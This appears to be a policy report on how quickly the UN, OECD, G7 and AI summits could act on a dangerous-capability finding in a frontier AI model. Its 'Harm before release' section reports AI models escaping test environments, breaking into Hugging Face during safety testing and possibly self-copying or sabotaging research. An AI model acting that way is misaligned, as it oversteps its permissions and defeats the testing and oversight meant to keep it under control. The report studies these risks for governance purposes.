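Even regular testers publish little about some of the most capable models. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists no evaluation reports dated between 19 November 2025 and 26 June 2026, a period in which five models set records on Epoch AI's index. METR examined Mythos 5 during that period, but the public has seen only the excerpt in Anthropic's system card. The table therefore can't be used to calculate an industry average, but it shows that the two companies behind most of the recent records have launched leading models after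 outside tests of about a week.

### What is left after a finding

Suppose a tester has eight days with a model and finds a dangerous capability at the end of the fourth, and the developer plans to launch as soon as testing ends. Any outside body then has four days in total to receive notice, verify the finding, make a decision and implement it.

Notifying others could take all four days left before launch, because a tester bound by a non-disclosure agreement may have to leave that to the developer. Suppose the developer notifies them at once and a second institute repeats the test. If the test takes three working days, the shortest time AISI had for any whole model in the table, one day remains for governments to decide and for the developer to carry out the decision. If it takes eight days, as it did at the first institute, it ends four days after launch.

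Actual launches have left a little more time. Four days into AISI's test of Opus 4.5, on Sunday 16 November, seven full days remained before Anthropic released the model on Monday 24 November. SecureBio finished testing GPT-5.5 two weeks before its release, so a finding halfway through the test would have left 17 full days. Under the EU standard, a halfway finding would leave ten business days even if the launch immediately followed the test. Under the newer US order, which provides for up to 30 days of early access, it would leave about 15 calendar days on the same assumption.

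The developer can also postpone the launch, as Anthropic did indefinitely with Mythos Preview, so asking for a delay is the most useful step an outside body could attempt within four days. The request needs much less evidence than a permanent restriction, and if the developer agrees, the body gains time for the other steps. If the developer refuses, the body is unlikely to manage anything stronger before the launch.

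### Harm before release

In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* disputed the assumption behind all of this, that a model is harmless until the public can use it. Thieves could steal the model's parameters, and withdrawing the product later would not recover them. Employees could misuse the model in secret. The model could also pursue goals that nobody gave it, for instance by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers. A test just before launch comes too late for any of these if the company has already been using the model for weeks. METR still considers such tests necessary because they can prevent misuse by customers.

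By 2026 these dangers were less hypothetical. In June, Anthropic judged that a sophisticated, well-resourced state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of accessing Mythos 5's biological capabilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the model's parameters. In July, OpenAI's models acted on their own during safety testing and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. During outside testing, Mythos 5.1 exploited a flaw in its closed test environment to read files outside it, which Anthropic rated a low-severity incident. Axios quoted Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, as saying that external deployment is "just no longer the important barrier for harm."

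He is right about models that act against their developers' wishes, and METR's argument covers theft as well. But his remark goes too far for misuse by people with few resources, who can't steal a well-guarded model and have to wait until a company offers it. The Frontier Model Forum similarly treats misuse by low-resource actors as a risk that mostly needs wide deployment, and warns that autonomy, deception and capabilities useful to sophisticated adversaries could be dangerous earlier. Release is therefore still a sensible deadline for keeping a model's help with bioweapons away from novices, but checks against theft by a state need to happen sooner.

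Some companies and testers have begun to test models earlier. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI introduced alignment tests that a model must pass before staff can use it, followed by a period of restricted use, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). METR has tried assessing companies on a regular schedule, whether or not they are about to launch anything. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models between 16 February and 16 March for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and METR ran a second exercise from August to October. In its June progress report, METR (2026) calls regular assessments much more promising than tests tied to a public launch for judging the risk of misaligned models.

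Earlier tests would give an outside body more time to prevent public misuse. Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally six weeks before the announcement, during METR's first exercise. A finding in the first days of internal use would have given governments about 40 days before the announcement. Earlier tests would not help against theft or a model acting on its own, because those dangers begin as soon as the model exists. To act before then, a body would need a warning during training, based on a forecast of the model's capabilities.

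### Findings after release

Better prompts and tools, like larger token budgets, can bring out new abilities months after launch, too late for any pre-launch testing deadline. Developers also improve models after announcing them, and tests of an earlier version cannot reveal abilities that only a later one has. AISI tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview about a month after the announcement. It completed a simulated attack on industrial control systems in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before (Shah 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

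Developers may also find errors in a test only after a model's release. In June 2026, when Claude Opus 4.7 had been on the market for more than a month, Anthropic reran its test of how much a model can speed up the training of a small language model, because a bug had made earlier scores depend on which processor each run used. Opus 4.7's score rose by 46%, though the correction did not change Anthropic's overall conclusion that progress was rapid.

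## How long the UN General Assembly takes to act

In September 2024 the members of the UN General Assembly promised to create a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on how to govern it. The panel published its first report 647 days later. This decision is unusually easy to measure because UN staff published dates for almost every step. It also includes most of the work an international body can face: agreeing on a text, choosing people and getting them to produce something. But creating an institution is slow by nature. The Assembly's first resolution on AI, adopted in March 2024, set up no new body, and American diplomats needed only about three months of talks to negotiate it.

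### From promise to first report

The Assembly promised the panel in the Global Digital Compact, which it adopted on 22 September 2024 as an annex to a broader declaration, the Pact for the Future. The Compact did not specify who would choose the panel's experts or what they would be free to write. The Assembly settled both questions on 26 August 2025 in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities*.

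| Stage | Dates | Days | Record-setting models released meanwhile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waiting for talks to begin | 22 Sep 2024 to 17 Jan 2025 | 117 | 1 |
| Negotiating the resolution | 17 Jan to 26 Aug 2025 | 221 | 4 |
| Choosing the panel's members | 26 Aug 2025 to 12 Feb 2026 | 170 | 4 |
| Writing the preliminary report | 12 Feb to 1 Jul 2026 | 139 | 3 |
| Whole process | 22 Sep 2024 to 1 Jul 2026 | 647 | 12 |

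The last column counts models that set a record on Epoch AI's index. The best score rose from 136.6 to 162.5 during the process, a bigger gain than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. The negotiation alone took 221 days, while rival developers took at most 216 days to match a record in the twelve cases since 2024. At METR's current doubling time, the length of task that a model can complete would roughly quadruple in 221 days.

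The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance followed in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Governments there discussed a preliminary report, and the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) expects to publish its first comprehensive report in 2027. The second Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

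### Seven months of drafting

Ambassadors Maritza Chan Valverde of Costa Rica and Héctor José Gómez Hernández of Spain ran the negotiation. They began with consultations, in which governments explained what they wanted before anyone proposed wording. On 28 February 2025 the ambassadors summarised the responses in a non-binding "elements paper". On 19 March they issued a "zero draft", the first text written as a resolution. Governments then worked through it in five meetings called readings, and the ambassadors issued revised drafts on 15 May, 4 June, 24 June and 17 July.

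The schedule in the UN's *AI Panel and Dialogue* shows twelve meetings with governments between 17 January and 11 June, and none in the remaining 76 days of the seven-month process. It may omit some informal talks, but meetings still took up a small part of that time. Between meetings, diplomats wait for instructions from their capitals, blocs work out joint positions and the people running the talks look for compromises. More frequent meetings would speed up the process only if governments also changed their positions faster.

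The ambassadors twice thought they were nearly done. In their letter of 4 June, published by the UN (2025), they told delegations that the talks were entering the final stage, but adoption was still 83 days away. That month the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of 134 developing countries, said it could not support the draft, according to Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025). The bloc wanted more help for developing countries with their own AI policies and laws.

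On 17 July Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) tried a silence procedure, under which the draft would count as agreed unless a member objected by 1 p.m. the next day. This method saves a meeting and makes objectors identify themselves, but it is fast only when the members already agree. At least one member evidently objected, because a fifth revision, dated 1 August, accompanied the UN's *Letter from the President of the General Assembly* (2025), which went out with the final draft later that month. The Assembly adopted the resolution 39 days after the silence deadline.

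Most of the recorded disputes were about who would control the panel. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for the developing countries, describes them in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. His side wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and to have a larger role in nominating its experts. Wealthier countries opposed any channel for government influence. Iran went further than most and declared that selection "must remain firmly under the authority of Member States" (Rahimi-Midani, 2025, *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger*).

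These were reasonable things to argue about, since governments have little use for a panel they suspect of bias, and the climate and biodiversity panels have rules on the same questions. But the argument had almost nothing to do with AI models' capabilities, so a frightening test result in May 2025 would not necessarily have ended it sooner.

### What the negotiators traded away

The early drafts emphasized speed more than the final resolution did. In the UN's *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the panel was to do horizon scanning and offer "early warnings on rapidly evolving AI technologies", which is close to the notice step of a response. The zero draft, as reproduced in comments by the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025), had no early warnings but called for "timely and adaptive outputs". The first revision kept "timely". The second, published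 by the UN as *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), dropped it, and no later draft restored it.

The negotiators also gave up a body that could have discussed the panel's findings. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) describes a "Plenary on AI" in the first revision, a permanent offshoot of the Assembly that would have met twice a year. That is far too rarely for an emergency, but governments would have had a standing place to discuss the panel's work. The second revision replaced the plenary with a single yearly conversation between the panel and the Assembly. The third allowed two, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), and that number stayed in the final text.

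The plan for what governments would do with the panel's evidence changed with each revision. The first called for the Assembly to adopt a declaration on AI governance. The second had only a chapter in the 2027 review of the Compact. The third had a full resolution on AI governance, which proved contentious, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025). The fourth returned to a declaration, which governments would negotiate. Under the adopted text, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue will hold consultations on "common understandings", which the review can then take into account. Governments spent seven months on a resolution that postponed the question of rules for at least two years.

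The first Dialogue also took place ten months later than originally planned. The zero draft had scheduled it for September 2025 in New York, but under the adopted resolution there was only a launch event that month.

In the zero draft, the UN Secretary-General would have appointed a core committee of twenty experts, and the Assembly would have elected an advisory committee of forty. The ICC liked the small committee because it could move quickly. Governments instead agreed on a single panel of forty members, whom the Secretary-General would recommend and the Assembly would appoint. Nominations closed on 31 October 2025, according to IISD's *UN Drives Global Cooperation on AI Governance* (2025), and the Assembly voted 104 days later.

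In August 2025 the Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus, meaning without a vote because no member objected. The United States first openly tried to stop the process in February 2026, when its representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and demanded a recorded vote. The UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* gives the result as 117 to 2, with two abstentions. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against.

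The General Assembly doesn't need consensus to act. It can outvote even a very powerful member in an afternoon, so seeking everyone's agreement in 2025 was a political choice. That choice made sense because most of the companies that build record-setting models are American, and an Assembly vote does not oblige them to share information with the panel.

### What the panel can do between annual reports

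Under resolution 79/325, the panel may write "thematic briefs" whenever it thinks them necessary, and its co-chairs may update the Assembly up to twice a year. The panel can also set up working groups and consult outside experts informally.

The panel's reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", which rules out recommendations. Tanner and colleagues report that in July 2026 the co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the panel's evidence. The panel could explain why a model was dangerous but could not ask for its release to be delayed.

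The panel's job is to synthesise and analyse existing research. It can assess what developers and testers publish or are willing to tell it, but it cannot verify a finding that a developer keeps private, because it has no mandate to test models and no right of access to them.

Military AI is outside the panel's remit. Global Partners Digital worried that this would exclude many systems with both civilian and military uses, and Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) raised the same question. For example, a model that can break into web browsers is equally useful to a criminal gang and to an army's hackers, but the panel can assess only the gang's use of it. This may be less of an obstacle in practice, because one of the panel's seven working groups covers security and the panel chose a security incident for its first brief.

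That brief is the best evidence of how fast the panel can work. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, and the panel published its assessment 52 to 82 days later, on 21 September, according to the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). It released an unedited version so that world leaders would have it during their yearly gathering in New York. The panel had been planning briefs on the environment, child safety and governance instruments, so it was evidently able to change its plans. Neither governments nor the UN had to approve the text.

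In eight of the twelve cases where a rival matched a record-setting model, the rival took more than 82 days, so a brief written as quickly as this one would have come out in time to inform governments. But this brief dealt with an incident that people were already discussing widely. Forty outsiders would have found it much harder to assess a private test result known to one company and one institute under a non-disclosure agreement.

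Oweke notes that briefs, which are written faster than annual reports, receive less scientific scrutiny. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, criticised the choice of incident and argued that the panel had treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery. The criticism seems partly fair, although the panel itself wrote that the immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked. As a warning, a disputed brief after two months is probably worth more than an agreed report after a year. But the panel's influence depends on the trust of governments that disagree with one another, and a few careless briefs could destroy that trust.

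Ressa told the Assembly on 19 June 2026 that when forty scientists must agree, they "build toward the center". She described the coming report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", according to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). A government that waits for the panel to call something dangerous may therefore wait for stronger proof than it would want in an emergency.

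### A faster scientific report

The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also chairs, faced the problem of yearly publication before the UN panel existed. Its first full edition came out in January 2025 and its second in February 2026. In between, its writers added two shorter "Key Updates" because they had concluded that the field was changing too fast for a yearly report. The October 2025 update covered new capabilities and their implications for risk, and the November 2025 update covered safeguards and risk management.

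Work on the report also started much sooner. An interim version appeared in May 2024, about six and a half months after governments commissioned it. The British government provided the staff and chose the chair, and about thirty countries nominated advisers. Nobody had to negotiate a resolution among 193 members or put the list of experts to a vote. The UN panel's preliminary report came out just over 21 months after the Compact, but the panel took less than five months to write it once it had members. Most of the difference came from setting up the panel, which governments will not have to do again unless they let it lapse.

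The UN's AI panel reports every year, which is quick by UN standards. According to Oweke, the UN's climate panel reports in cycles of six to seven years and its biodiversity panel in cycles of about three. Minkara (2026), of the UN's information centre in Washington, calls the AI panel "considerably agile" for its annual reporting. Annalena Baerbock, the president of the Assembly, was more critical of the UN as a whole when she opened the June briefing, reminding delegates "how bureaucratic and slow this place sometimes can be".

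### The Security Council

The UN has much faster procedures for threats to peace. The UN Charter requires each of the Security Council's fifteen members to keep a representative at headquarters at all times. Under the Council's rules of procedure, its president must call a meeting when any member asks for one, and in urgent cases can send out the agenda with the meeting notice. Article 99 of the Charter also lets the Secretary-General bring to the Council any matter he or she believes may threaten international peace.

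The Council can also issue orders, and no other international body could have imposed a new legal duty on nearly every country within three weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Council passed its first resolution on the attacks on 12 September. On 28 September, it adopted resolution 1373, which required every UN member to make the financing of terrorism a crime.

The Security Council could easily meet to discuss a dangerous model, because such meetings need no agreed text. It met on AI in July 2023 and again on 23 September 2026, two days after the panel's brief on the Hugging Face incident, with Bengio attending. To impose obligations, the Council would first have to determine that there was a threat to peace. It would then need nine votes in favour and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States.

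The legal part may be easier than it looks. In September 2014 the Security Council determined that the Ebola outbreak in West Africa was a threat to international peace and security, so a threat need not involve an army. Resolution 1540, from 2004, already obliges all states to keep terrorists and other non-state groups from getting nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. A test showing that a model could guide novices through making a pathogen would raise a similar concern. The main difference is that Ebola had killed more than 2,000 people by the time the Council acted, whereas a finding before release concerns harm that nobody has yet suffered.

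The veto is the bigger obstacle. American companies build most of the record-setting models and Chinese companies build the best open-weight ones, so an order to delay or withdraw a leading model would usually fall on a company whose government could veto it. The Covid-19 pandemic showed how disagreement between these two governments can delay the Security Council. On 23 March 2020 the Secretary-General called for a worldwide ceasefire so that countries could fight the virus. Endorsing the call would have placed no burden on either government, but the Council took 100 days to do it, largely because the United States and China could not agree on whether to mention the World Health Organization.

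When the American representative objected to the AI panel in 2026, she urged the UN to concentrate on its core missions, naming international peace and security first. Her government might therefore have more trouble dismissing a finding about bioweapons than a general discussion of AI. She also warned the UN against trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition, and an order to hold back an American model would look very much like that. A Security Council resolution is more plausible if the United States wants one, for instance to stop the spread of a foreign open-weight model, but China could then veto it.

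### Emergency special sessions

In 1950, when the Soviet Union was blocking the Security Council over Korea, the General Assembly adopted a resolution called "Uniting for Peace". Under it, the Assembly can take up an apparent threat to peace and recommend collective measures if disagreement among the Council's permanent members, such as a veto, keeps the Council from dealing with the threat. An emergency special session can open within 24 hours of a request from a majority of all UN members, currently 97, or from nine members of the Council, whose request cannot be vetoed.

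Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 showed how fast this can go:

- 24 February: the invasion began.
- 25 February: Russia vetoed a Council resolution.
- 27 February: the Council called an emergency special session.
- 28 February: the session opened.
- 2 March: the Assembly demanded a Russian withdrawal by 141 votes to 5.

The Assembly spent 221 days on the AI resolution but needed only six for this one. It was condemning something everybody could see, didn't have to design an institution, and was willing to vote instead of waiting for consensus.

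If governments learned of a dangerous model three days after the finding, a second institute took eight days to confirm it, and the Council and Assembly then moved as fast as they did in 2022, the Assembly would adopt its resolution on day 17. That is too late for most launches, because many testers have had only about a week with a model, and a finding can come at any point in that week. In eleven of the twelve cases, the resolution would have come before a rival caught up, and in most of them governments would have had time to act on the recommendation.

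The first two steps of this calculation are doubtful because 97 governments or nine Council members would have to accept a technical result that most of them could not check, and agree that the model threatened peace. In 2022, governments did not need an institute to confirm that tanks had crossed the border. Nobody has used the procedure for a danger that existed only in test results.

The outcome would also be a recommendation. The Assembly could ask governments to delay a release, share a list of software flaws or help poorer countries patch their systems. A government that already wanted to act could point to the vote as support, but an unwilling government could ignore it, as Russia did when the Assembly demanded that it withdraw its troops from Ukraine.

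### The emergency platform

In 2021 Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an "emergency platform" that would have brought together governments, UN agencies, development banks, companies and outside experts when a shock hit many countries at once. It was to be a set of procedures, without a permanent staff or building, and would have ended when the crisis was over. In a March 2023 policy brief, his examples of such shocks included the release of a dangerous biological agent and large-scale disruption in cyberspace, two of the main harms that people fear from frontier models.

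Agreeing beforehand on what would trigger the platform would have saved time. Guterres asked the Assembly for standing authority to convene it, so that he would not have to wait for a new mandate to be negotiated in the middle of a crisis. He would still have consulted the affected governments and the heads of the main UN bodies. The platform could have brought the people who controlled the model, the software and the hospitals into one meeting within days, though it could not have overruled a government or a company.

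In the Pact for the Future, governments did not give the Secretary-General that authority. They agreed to strengthen the response to "complex global shocks" and asked him to consider approaches to doing so, within his existing authority and in consultation with member states. He can still invite governments and AI companies to a meeting at any time, and some might attend.

The Pact's wording would also have been a problem for AI. It defines a complex global shock as an event with severely disruptive consequences for a significant share of countries and of the world's population. A test result would not meet that definition. A model would first have to cause a disaster across many countries, and by then the most useful deadlines would have passed. Emergency systems for health and nuclear accidents have earlier triggers, and a platform meant to prevent harm from a model would need one too.

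### Legitimacy and shared evidence

Many diplomats would say that speed is the wrong standard for judging the Assembly. *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (United Nations Foundation, 2026) summarises a meeting where participants described the UN as the only forum in which every country has an equal seat. They expected the Dialogue to build trust and a common understanding over time, not to give immediate answers. Egriselda López, a co-chair of the first Dialogue, told UN News (2026) that it was the UN's first platform for discussing AI governance. Chatham House calls the new bodies "mostly powerless" and thinks they are poorly suited to a sudden AI crisis, but considers them worth having because norms can matter without being binding.

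Governments' priorities support this defence. In the more than 1,500 written submissions made before the Dialogue, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, meaning help for countries that lack computing power and expertise. Most other groups put safety first. Most UN members have no frontier developer to regulate and a good deal to lose if they miss out on the technology, so they are unlikely to have designed the Dialogue to respond to emergencies.

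Shared evidence can also save time later. Verification is slow partly because governments distrust one another's experts. The panel has members from 33 countries, including Russia, and Ressa told the Assembly that the members reached consensus on most issues with surprising ease. If such a group has already established that models can cause a certain kind of harm, governments have less to argue about when a company reports that its new model causes it. This helps even if the panel itself never reacts to anything within a week.

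The defence is weaker on the timing of the evidence. In its preliminary report, the panel warned that by the time the evidence on AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it. In its September brief, the panel suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the UN can leave urgent dangers to others. Legitimacy also helps little if the members never use it. Ressa told UN News, "Now the question is, will its Member States move?"

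Governments have some time to settle matters that do not depend on any particular model. Diplomats at the United Nations Foundation's meeting listed the lack of common definitions of harm, safety thresholds and testing methods as a major gap. Taking seven months to negotiate these would be acceptable, as long as governments finished before they needed them. The Dialogue has only one more session under its present mandate. In the session that opens in September 2027, the Assembly can decide whether to continue the Dialogue.

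## How long the OECD, the G7 and the AI summits take to act

The G7 and the OECD usually decide sooner than the UN General Assembly, though by less than one would expect given that far fewer governments have to agree. In 2023 the G7 wrote a code of conduct for AI developers in just over five months. Another 540 days passed before the first companies reported publicly on how they were following it.

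### How the two bodies decide

Committees of officials from member governments do most of the OECD's work. The Digital Policy Committee handles AI and has had a working party on it since 2022. Outside experts and OECD staff help to draft a text, the committee approves it, and the OECD Council adopts it by consensus. A reluctant member can abstain instead of objecting. According to the OECD, a binding Decision then applies to every member except those that abstained. This stops one government from holding up the rest, but a Decision on frontier models would achieve little if the United States abstained.

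The OECD Council itself is not especially slow. It adopted 15 new or updated legal instruments between May 2024 and June 2025, according to the OECD (2025). Most OECD instruments are not binding, but these 15 included a binding Decision on shipping waste across borders. Members could choose to adopt a Decision on AI too.

The G7 has no council, and its presidency passes to another member every 1 January. That country calls the meetings and proposes the agenda. Officials in a Digital and Tech Working Group prepare texts on AI, ministers approve them, and leaders may endorse them at the yearly summit. This process can take just a few hours when the members already agree. On the day Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, G7 leaders met by video and issued a joint statement. On AI, however, the G7 relies on OECD staff for much of the drafting and testing, so a G7 request often becomes an OECD project.

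### The Hiroshima AI Process

G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. On 30 October they published eleven guiding principles and a more detailed code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI. Companies that follow the code test their models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, invest in cybersecurity and publish what their models can and can't do.

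The dates below come from *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline by the advocacy group Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP); the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024); and a log kept by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The count starts on 21 May 2023, the last day of the Hiroshima summit.

| Step | Dates | Days | G7 presidency |
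| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writing the principles and code | 21 May to 30 Oct 2023 | 162 | Japan |
| Waiting for a request to monitor the code | 30 Oct 2023 to 15 Mar 2024 | 137 | Japan, then Italy |
| Drafting a reporting form | 15 Mar to 9 Jul 2024 | 116 | Italy |
| Trying out the form | 9 Jul to 6 Sep 2024 | 59 | Italy |
| Revising the form | 6 Sep to 26 Dec 2024 | 111 | Italy |
| Preparing the launch | 26 Dec 2024 to 7 Feb 2025 | 43 | Italy, then Canada |
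| Collecting the first reports | 7 Feb to 22 Apr 2025 | 74 | Canada |
| Whole process | 21 May 2023 to 22 Apr 2025 | 702 | |

The code was quick partly because it built on the OECD's AI Principles of 2019 and on promises that leading AI companies had made to the White House. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) quotes Ben Buchanan, President Biden's adviser on AI, as saying that the code was "built heavily upon" those promises. Even so, 162 days is a long time in the AI industry, where a rival matched a record-setting model in less time in eleven of the twelve cases since September 2024.

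The reporting form took 329 days from request to launch, longer than any rival needed in those twelve cases. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and a dozen other organisations helped to develop it, according to the OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process*. Twenty organisations in ten countries then tested it, and the OECD presented the results to the G7 only 12 days after the trial ended. The remaining months went on comparing the form with other reporting schemes to avoid duplication, designing a website and proposing a brand for participating companies. These steps make sense for a scheme that should last for years, but governments could skip nearly all of them in an emergency.

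CAIDP lists 17 organisations that published reports on 22 April 2025, while *Reporting Framework*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, counts 19 companies in April. The first round eventually produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

The OECD launched a revised form on 28 May 2026, 475 days after the original. Ten models set capability records in that time. The new version is simpler for small firms, has separate questions for companies that build models and those that only use them, and covers AI agents. By the launch, more than fifty organisations had promised to fill it in (OECD, 2026), including OpenAI and Microsoft but not Anthropic, Google or Meta.

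### Deadlines in December, new priorities in January

A presidency gives officials a deadline and a government that wants credit for a result. In October 2023, the G7 leaders told ministers to finish a wider framework by the end of the year, when Japan's presidency also ended (G7, 2023). The ministers endorsed the framework at an online meeting on 1 December, and their statement presented it as evidence that "democracies can act quickly" (G7, 2023). Italy's officials concluded the talks on the reporting form on 26 December 2024, five days before their presidency ended.

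The handover from Japan to Italy went fairly well. Before Japan left the chair, ministers agreed on a work plan for the following year that included proposals for monitoring the code, but they took 105 days to ask the OECD to develop them.

The next handover, to Canada, brought a bigger change. In June 2025, G7 leaders issued a Statement on AI for Prosperity that, as Kraus points out, does not contain the word "safety". They wanted businesses to adopt AI faster and power grids to keep up with it. An annex mentioned the Hiroshima process as a way to build trust. Officials kept that process going even though leaders were mostly focused on other things, and in December ministers asked the OECD to make companies' reports easier to understand.

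In 2026, under France's presidency, G7 ministers met in Paris around the time the revised form was launched. Less than three weeks later, leaders gathered in Évian and adopted nine declarations. Tanner and colleagues note that none of the leaders' texts referred to the Hiroshima process. The leaders were still interested in AI, but they used a different channel from the one their predecessors had spent three years building. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind joined them for a working lunch, and in the G7's *Leaders' statement for a more balanced, durable, resilient growth* (2026) the leaders gave finance ministers and central bank governors a task on frontier AI.

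The rotation is only part of the explanation. Kraus gives more weight to the change of government in Washington in January 2025, competition with China and lobbying by AI companies. France had already turned against strict EU rules for general-purpose models in late 2023, before the American election. Canada took over the G7 in the same month that President Trump took office, so it is impossible to tell from the timing which change mattered more. Digital policy as a whole still accounted for a record 47% of the leaders' commitments in 2025, according to the G7 Research Group (2026), but its share fell at Évian.

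The rotation of the G7 chair probably does harm by making it easy to drop a subject. A new chair can let the Hiroshima process lapse by putting something else on the agenda, without anyone proposing to end it or voting against it. How fast the G7 responds to a dangerous-capability finding therefore depends on when in the year the finding arrives. In September, the chair has time to act and a reason to want one more success, but in late December it has only a few days left and its successor has already planned the next year.

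### The OECD's AI Principles

The OECD took a year to produce its best-known text on AI, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), usually called the AI Principles. It was the first AI standard that governments had agreed on together. The Digital Policy Committee decided to form an expert group in May 2018. The group had more than fifty members and met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee approved a draft at a special meeting on 14 and 15 March, and ministers adopted it in the Council 68 days later, on 22 May.

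OECD members revised one part of the AI Principles much faster. On 16 October 2023 the committee approved a new definition of an AI system, making clear that the Principles covered models that generate text and images. The Council adopted it 23 days later, on 8 November. This is the best evidence that the OECD can act within weeks, but it also suggests that a change must be narrow to pass that quickly. The members were updating a single definition that their experts had already discussed. Even so, the update came eleven months after ChatGPT's release had made the old definition look dated.

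A fuller revision followed on 3 May 2024, almost five years after the original, because the Council had asked for a review after five years. One addition was that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission AI systems that risk causing undue harm. Developers of closed models can comply by keeping the ability to shut them down, but developers of open-weight models cannot.

### A common form for incident reports

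The OECD has also worked on the notice step by defining AI incidents. If countries describe incidents differently, one country's warning may be hard for another to interpret or compare with its own records. Experts held the first workshops on definitions in July 2022, according to the OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024). A dedicated expert group started in January 2023, and the OECD published the definitions in May 2024.

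*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) then turned the definitions into a form. It collected 88 possible questions from four existing systems, including a database of AI incidents and a portal for product recalls, and kept 29. Governments approved the form by written procedure on 13 December 2024, and publication took another 77 days. The work lasted about 31 months from the first workshop to publication.

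The form can be used to report dangerous-capability findings because it covers "hazards" as well as incidents. The OECD defines a hazard as an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to harm, so a test in which a model gained access to a power company's network would qualify. But anyone filing a report has to attach supporting material, which a tester under a non-disclosure agreement may not be free to share.

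Perset and colleagues argue that countries should agree on a format before building their own reporting systems, because changing those systems later would be expensive. This is a good reason to judge the 31 months of preparation less harshly, since the form could save days later if governments adopt it. As of July 2026, experts at the meeting that Tanner and colleagues describe were still discussing how to encourage governments to adopt it.

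The OECD currently gets its information on incidents from news reports, which its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor collects and sorts by theme (OECD, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, 2026). This is useful for studying trends, but the monitor can't give governments early notice of a result that a company has kept private, because it only covers what journalists have already reported.

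### No time limit for reporting or acting

None of these instruments obliges a company or a government to report a finding, or to act on one, within a set time. Under the Hiroshima principles, developers should "work towards" sharing information and reporting incidents. They can choose whether and when to fill in the reporting form, and the OECD invites those that do to update their answers once a year. It encouraged companies to submit the new version by 1 September 2026, but only so that analysts could include the answers in their next review. The form mostly concerns a company's general practices, such as how it assesses risks and handles incidents, so a company could answer every question fully without mentioning that a recent test had gone badly.

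Submitting the incident form is voluntary, but anyone who submits it must answer seven questions. Perset and colleagues also leave out guidance on preventing or correcting harm, so that each country can decide what to do with a report. The AI Principles set a deadline only for the Digital Policy Committee, which had to report to the Council after five years.

The voluntary reports may still help a little in an emergency. Companies told the OECD that filling in the form had improved coordination between their departments. A company that has written down who handles incidents and whom they should tell will probably respond faster when one occurs. This would matter to governments only if they wanted the information quickly.

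### The AI summits

The British government started a separate series of AI summits at Bletchley Park in 2023. The series has no founding treaty. Each summit has a different host, who chooses the theme and leads the negotiations on a closing statement.

| Summit | Dates | Days since the previous summit opened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley Park | 1–2 Nov 2023 | – |
| Seoul | 21–22 May 2024 | 202 |
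| Paris | 10–11 Feb 2025 | 265 |
| New Delhi | 16–20 Feb 2026 | 371 |
| Geneva (planned) | 21–22 Jun 2027 | 490 |

Each interval between AI summits has been longer than the one before. At least six models set capability records between the New Delhi summit and 9 November 2026, when the Geneva summit was more than seven months away. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview 46 days after the New Delhi summit closed and 440 days before the Geneva summit is due to open. The New Delhi dates come from PTI's *Switzerland to Host 2027 Global AI Summit in Geneva* (2026) and the Geneva dates from the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

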